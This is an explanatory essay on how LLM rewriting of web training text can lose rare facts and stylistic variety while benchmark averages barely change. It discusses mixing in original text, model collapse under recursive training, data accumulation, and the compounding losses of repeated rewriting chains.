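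The Vendi score is more sensitive to unusual texts than an average over pairs of texts, but it can still change very little when they disappear. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 texts has 50 that are unlike anything else, and the rest fall into ten equal groups of identical texts. Its Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct texts, is about 10.4. If a rewriter makes the 50 unusual texts match the ten groups, the score drops only to 10, even though 50 subjects have disappeared.

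### How an average can hold while the tail goes

Even a complete loss of rare knowledge may not be noticeable in a benchmark average. Suppose 1% of the questions need rare knowledge, and a model trained on original text answers 30% of those correctly. If rewriting reduces this to zero, the average over all questions falls by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. Niklaus and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49 points between seeds, so a developer comparing one run of each model could easily mistake the loss for random variation.

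More runs would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that gains on other questions cancel the loss. An improvement of just over 0.3 points on the other 99% of questions is enough to do this. When the overall gain is about 5 points, a developer has no reason to suspect that it would have been 5.3 without the loss.

| | Rare 1% of questions | Other 99% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
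| Original text | 30.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Rewritten text, no other change | 0.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Rewritten text, with a 5-point gain elsewhere | 0.0% | 55.0% | 54.5% |

These percentages are made up. A higher average is compatible with this effect, but none of the studies shows that rewriting causes it. Separate scores for rare and common subjects would show whether it does. Wang and colleagues split PopQA this way, using page views, but none of the 12 benchmarks in the Hugging Face experiments has such a split.

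Measuring a model's loss on human text avoids some of these difficulties because it covers every word, not just the answers to questions. But loss is also an average, and common tokens dominate it. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a rare name, and rewriting the training data raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

Kang and colleagues found that the rewritten text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the original web text, and that tokens missing from the training data had a high loss at test time. Their examples include fragments of Danish and Turkish. Yet the original text, which had the widest vocabulary and was closest to the test data, did not give the lowest loss overall. A narrower vocabulary may therefore be acceptable if the goal is overall performance, but it may not be acceptable to users who write in Danish.

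Benchmarks measure abilities people want. Far more people need a model that can read a document or do arithmetic than one that can name the last keeper of the Strathmorrow ferry, and a developer with a limited budget can reasonably prefer the first. This is a good reason to use rewritten text, but a developer can't judge whether the gain is worth the loss without knowing how much rare content is lost. Rare subjects together also matter to more people than any one of them does, since someone with no interest in ferries may need to know about a discontinued tractor part.

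### How much original text to keep

The other response is to mix rewritten text with original text, and the results strongly support it. Adding original text raised the average score for tutorials from 12.32 to 14.30 and improved all four formats, though math problems gained only 0.11 points. It also restored the HellaSwag scores. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of text work best together, because rewriting can't reproduce the linguistic variety of the web.

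The best share of rewritten text seems to depend on the measure. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90% and found that benchmark averages were highest between 60% and 80%. The average was 16.7 at 90%, still above the 16.4 for an even split. Kang and colleagues, who measured loss on human text, estimated the best share at about 30%, though their detailed search tested nothing between 20% and 50%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rewriters and source pages, but it suggests that a developer who chooses a mixture by benchmark scores could keep less original text than one who chooses by how well the model predicts human writing.

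Mixing original web text with rewritten text preserves a rare fact only if the original version of the page containing it stays in the corpus. Any large sample of original web text will contain slang, typos and unusual sentences, so it can make up for much of the style that rewriting removes. But if rewriting removes Ishbel Munro's name, the sample can restore it only if it includes the original page about the ferry.

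Suppose a fact appears on only one page and has a 73% chance of surviving rewriting, which is the coverage Wang and colleagues measured for WRAP. If the developer keeps both versions of every page, the fact is certain to survive. Replacing a random half of the pages with rewrites lowers its chance of surviving to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 87%. Replacing 80% of them lowers it to about 78%, but benchmark averages would differ little among these choices.

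A developer can often train on both the original and rewritten pages, since the originals already exist. Keeping the originals is also useful if later models will train on the new model's output. These comparisons cover only one round of training, so they don't test that situation.

But a developer who rewrote a page because it was unsafe to train on can't put the original back. Adding the original 4chan posts, for example, would return the abuse that the sanitizer removed. Safe text from other pages can restore ordinary human style, as it did in the SafeWeb mixtures, but it can't supply a fact that was only on the unsafe page. The rewrite has to preserve that fact, and the scores of mixed corpora are a poor guide to whether it does.

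## Repeated training on model output

Researchers have become wary of model-written training text in general because of the risk of model collapse, in which losses build up as each new model trains on the previous one's output. But in most experiments on model collapse, models wrote new text instead of rewriting existing documents, so only some of the results apply to rewriting.

### Nine generations of a small model

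*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution, where rare content lies. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

"The Curse of Recursion" fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. The text was split into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated another. The paper prints samples up to generation 9.

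Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 115 to 34. Later generations trained on no original text lost some of that improvement, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor. Those runs lasted ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

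Text from the later generations is odd rather than bland. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture, while generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that it would never have produced. Because these false rarities appeared while real rare content was vanishing, a simple count of unusual phrases could miss the loss.

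Some of the decline probably came from Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most probable. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that even a perfect model would produce too much common text with such methods.

### How chance removes rare items

Rare items can disappear even if the model is perfect and the sampling is fair. Suppose an item has probability *p*, and the next model trains on *n* random samples. The item is absent from one sample with probability 1 − *p*, and from all of them with probability

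(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an item should appear once on average in a sample (*np* = 1), the chance that it doesn't appear at all is about 37% for large *n*. If it should appear three times on average, the chance is about 5%.

An item that is absent can't come back if the next model learns only from those samples. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. A new die weighted to match those rolls would never land on 2. (Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost name isn't strictly impossible, but a model is very unlikely to write "Ishbel Munro, ferry keeper, 1911–1914" by luck.)

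Fair sampling doesn't favor common items on average. An item expected to appear once has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more often. A scarce item can become more common again in later rounds, but an item that disappears can't return. If the sampling is repeated long enough, only one item remains.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus. The table applies the formula from one of their models, in which each word's count varies independently.

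| Original occurrences | Still present after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time. This is true of fairly frequent words, but forgetting is fast for an item that occurs once.

An overall measure of diversity would barely show this loss of rare items. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that the chance of two random draws differing is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, where *n* is the number of samples per generation. With 1,000 samples, that chance falls by only 1% over ten generations, while an item that started with one occurrence has an 84% chance of disappearing.

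### Summaries, stories and a French plural

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same effect in more realistic tasks. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model to summarize news, complete scientific abstracts and write stories. Over six rounds, each new model trained only on its predecessor's output. The variety of words, meanings and sentence structures declined, most noticeably in the more creative tasks.

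Summarizing news is the closest of the three tasks to rewriting because the model is given the whole article. For abstracts, the model has less source text. In one example, it received a title and first sentence about a Chinese research group's translation system. The real abstract describes translation between Chinese and Japanese, but the first model's version also includes work on English and German.

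Losing a form can affect grammar as well as style. In *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), Eva Vanmassenhove recalls earlier experiments in which translation systems preferred the French masculine *président* to the feminine *présidente*. Under repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues connected such losses to scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data. *SynthSentry* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that collapse cuts off the tail of the distribution instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly. More text from the same source can't teach a model the content that was lost.

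### Keeping the earlier data

This changes if developers keep the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that, in practice, new text is added to the old text instead of replacing it.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports experiments with models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size for its successor. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss on the test stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the new stories were added to the old ones, loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data only partly explains this difference, since loss still rose, though more slowly, when models were trained on larger datasets made up entirely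 of new stories.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Under replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*<sup>2</sup>, so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

Accumulation also prevents sampling from removing rare content from the corpus. Munro's name stays in the corpus as long as the original ferry page does. But after nine additions, each the size of the original corpus, that page falls from one in a million to one in ten million, and a model might no longer learn from it.

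These experiments provide little evidence about the tail of web text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "real" data contained few rare facts to lose. A test on photographs of faces is more informative. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, but the error can stay bounded even when such details are lost.

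Seddik and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion about a different setup, in which each model trains on the original data plus output from only the latest model. They estimated how much synthetic text the training data can contain before the model collapses, and they advise using considerably less synthetic text than original text. The mixtures with the best benchmark scores in the Hugging Face experiments were above that level, at 60% to 80% rewritten text, but they involved a single round of rewriting, while the advice is for text sampled freely over many generations.

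*Position* (2025) adds that a lasting share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't always necessary.

### When accumulation is not enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can work even as the share of real data approaches zero. Their proof requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that each round has enough samples. They believe neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. They also constructed cases where the conditions don't hold, and the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though all the original data is kept. These artificial cases show that accumulation doesn't always work, but not that language models are likely to fail.

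Another way to limit the error is to generate more data each round. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), Xu, He and Cheng consider training on synthetic data alone. When the task is to estimate an average, a round with *n* samples adds an error of 1/*n*. Doubling the sample size every round keeps the total error at or below twice its starting value, but the tenth round needs 1,024 times as much data as the original. Slower growth can also work, as long as it is faster than linear. If the estimates are biased, the data has to grow faster still. Repeated rewriting would probably need this faster growth, because a rewriter that tends to replace "wee" with "small" is biased in every round.

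Later work refined these conditions in simple statistical models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data keeps the error bounded but adds no further benefit when sample sizes already grow each round. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact criterion for avoiding collapse when training treats real and generated data alike, but only for bell-curve distributions.

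Accumulation can also fail when software selects what to train on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied methods that rank thousands of variables, such as gene measurements, and keep the most relevant ones. When earlier models supply the labels used for ranking, the ranking can drift until useful variables score below useless ones. Keeping old data helps only if the combined data still produces a correct ranking, and a larger sample can't fix a ranking that has reversed. Their tests didn't involve text, but the filters that choose web pages play a similar role. If a filter learned from rewritten text to reject unusual pages, giving it more pages wouldn't make it keep the unusual ones.

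### Why one rewrite is different

In recursive training, the new corpus is sampled from a model trained on the whole old corpus. A page in the old corpus may have no counterpart in the new one, so whether the Strathmorrow ferry appears depends on how much probability the model gives it. In source-conditioned rewriting, the ferry page is in the prompt, so what survives depends mainly on that page, not on how rare ferries are in the corpus. The formula (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives the chance that *n* independent samples all miss an item of probability *p*, therefore doesn't describe rewriting.

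The rewriter also doesn't learn from its own output as it works through the corpus, so dropping Munro from one page doesn't affect how it treats the next. In recursive training, each generation learns its predecessor's mistakes. A single pass of rewriting can lose facts and flatten style, but it doesn't start the feedback that causes model collapse.

The *Nature* experiment is slightly closer to rewriting than this contrast suggests, because the models in every generation wrote each block from a prompt of real Wikipedia text. But they had to continue that text, and a 64-token prompt about church towers doesn't contain the facts that come next in the article.

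The analogy applies again when rewritten text is itself rewritten. One developer might publish a rewritten page, a second might collect it from the web and rewrite it, and a third might rewrite the second's version. If the original page has gone offline, or the developers have discarded their copies, each later developer can work only from the previous rewrite.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues simulated a similar process. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the entire previous dataset, and they continued training it on the result plus fresh human text. By the sixth stage, only about 15% of the data was human-written. They couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages, which is reassuring about one or two passes. However, because each stage continued training the same model, it could retain facts that had vanished from the text, which a model trained from scratch on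 the later text would not have learned.

### Three passes over the same page

If each pass independently kept 73% of the facts, the coverage measured for WRAP, three passes would keep about 39% (0.73<sup>3</sup>) and ten would keep about 4%.

Real losses should slow with each pass, because facts that survive one pass are more likely to survive the next. In the earlier mixture of 60% easy facts (with a survival rate of 0.95) and 40% awkward ones (0.40), the first pass removes most of the awkward facts, so 78% of the survivors are easy ones. The second pass keeps 83% of the remaining facts, and the third keeps 89% of those left after the second.

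| Passes | Every fact has a rate of 0.73 | 60% have 0.95, 40% have 0.40 | The same 27% always disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 53% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 39% | 54% | 73% |
| 5 | 21% | 47% | 73% |
| 10 | 4% | 36% | 73% |

A rewriter that always drops the same kind of fact does limited damage over repeated passes, because the text soon has no facts of that kind left.

The first pass may also make the remaining facts more likely to survive the next one. It probably leaves the page less crowded and closer to the rewriter's usual style, so the next pass is less likely to condense or rephrase it. A different rewriter or prompt could weaken this effect by dropping facts that the first had kept.

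### What a hundred passes leave

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested repeated passes through a model. They wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and marked 26 pieces of information in it. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the article 100 times, seeing only the previous version each time. They ran 100 of these chains.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived 100 passes. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 passes, after which the number settled at about nine. If every pass had kept the same share of pieces, that share would have been about 98.9%, and about 21 pieces would have remained after 20 passes. The early drop and long plateau would be expected if some pieces are much easier to keep than others.

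The name of the city survived in every chain, and mentions of the city council survived in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few passes. Ishbel Munro's dates would probably disappear before the name of the ferry.

The prompt exaggerates the loss because it told the model to share "the important parts", and the article shrank to about 50 words. A developer who asked for a complete rewrite should lose less. The test also covers only one article, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the figure of 8.8.

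Texts also lost viewpoints and became more alike in tone. After 100 passes, a text presenting three views on data privacy retained an average of only 0.91 of them. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with very different degrees of certainty. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least certain texts fell from 4.81 to 0.60, as cautious texts became more confident and confident texts became more cautious.

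In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English documents into other languages and back 100 times, using prompts that asked for the full meaning. They then measured the share of statements in the final text that the original supported. This measure detects false statements rather than missing ones.

In chains that mixed languages including French and Thai, the share fell to 5–8% by the tenth round and 4% by the hundredth. In one example, a text about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell on a passing car ended as one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Translation through French alone did far less damage, so the models' weakness in Thai explains much of the loss.

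They also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times in English. Similarity to the originals fell quickly, while accuracy declined more steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off by the end. So errors may keep accumulating after omissions have slowed, because a rewriter can always introduce a new mistake.

In a test with French, accuracy stayed almost stable after the first two rounds at a sampling temperature close to zero, but declined continuously at 1.0. However, low temperatures also suppress uncommon words, so developers face a trade-off.

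### Wording that goes in circles

Repeated rewriting can narrow the wording of a sentence while largely preserving its meaning. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models soon alternated between two similar versions. One original sentence says the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In the seventh version this became "dominating the minority", and the ninth version was almost identical to the seventh. Changing the prompt or switching between models didn't stop the alternation. The setup probably strengthened it, though, because each round passed on only the most probable of ten paraphrases.

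Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found more variation over 50 rounds of rewriting. When the model always chose the most likely token, sentences quickly fell into short cycles. When it sampled at a temperature of 0.7, it produced many more distinct versions. They conclude that repeated rewriting can raise or lower diversity, depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

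But one sentence taking many forms doesn't mean that different authors stay distinct. Geng and colleagues also cite a general mathematical result that bears on this. Let *X* and *Y* be the probability distributions of texts from two groups of writers, and let *P* be a rewriter with fixed settings. Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*, measures how different two distributions are. Then

*D*(*XP* ‖ *YP*) ≤ *D*(*X* ‖ *Y*).

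Passing both groups through the same rewriter, however many times, can never make them more different by this measure. The result doesn't show how quickly they converge, and a very careful rewriter could leave the gap almost unchanged. But once two writers' sentences are identical, no later pass can restore the difference without outside information.

### Returning to the originals

A developer who keeps the original text can avoid compounding losses by making every new version from it. Several versions made this way can also recover facts that one of them missed. If each rewrite independently keeps 73% of the facts, three rewrites of the original would together keep 98%, compared with 39% after three rewrites in sequence. With the mixture of easy and awkward facts, the figures are 91% and 54%.

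A company that sanitizes its users' messages may have to delete the originals for privacy reasons, and a better rewriting model then can't recover a harmless fact that the first one dropped.
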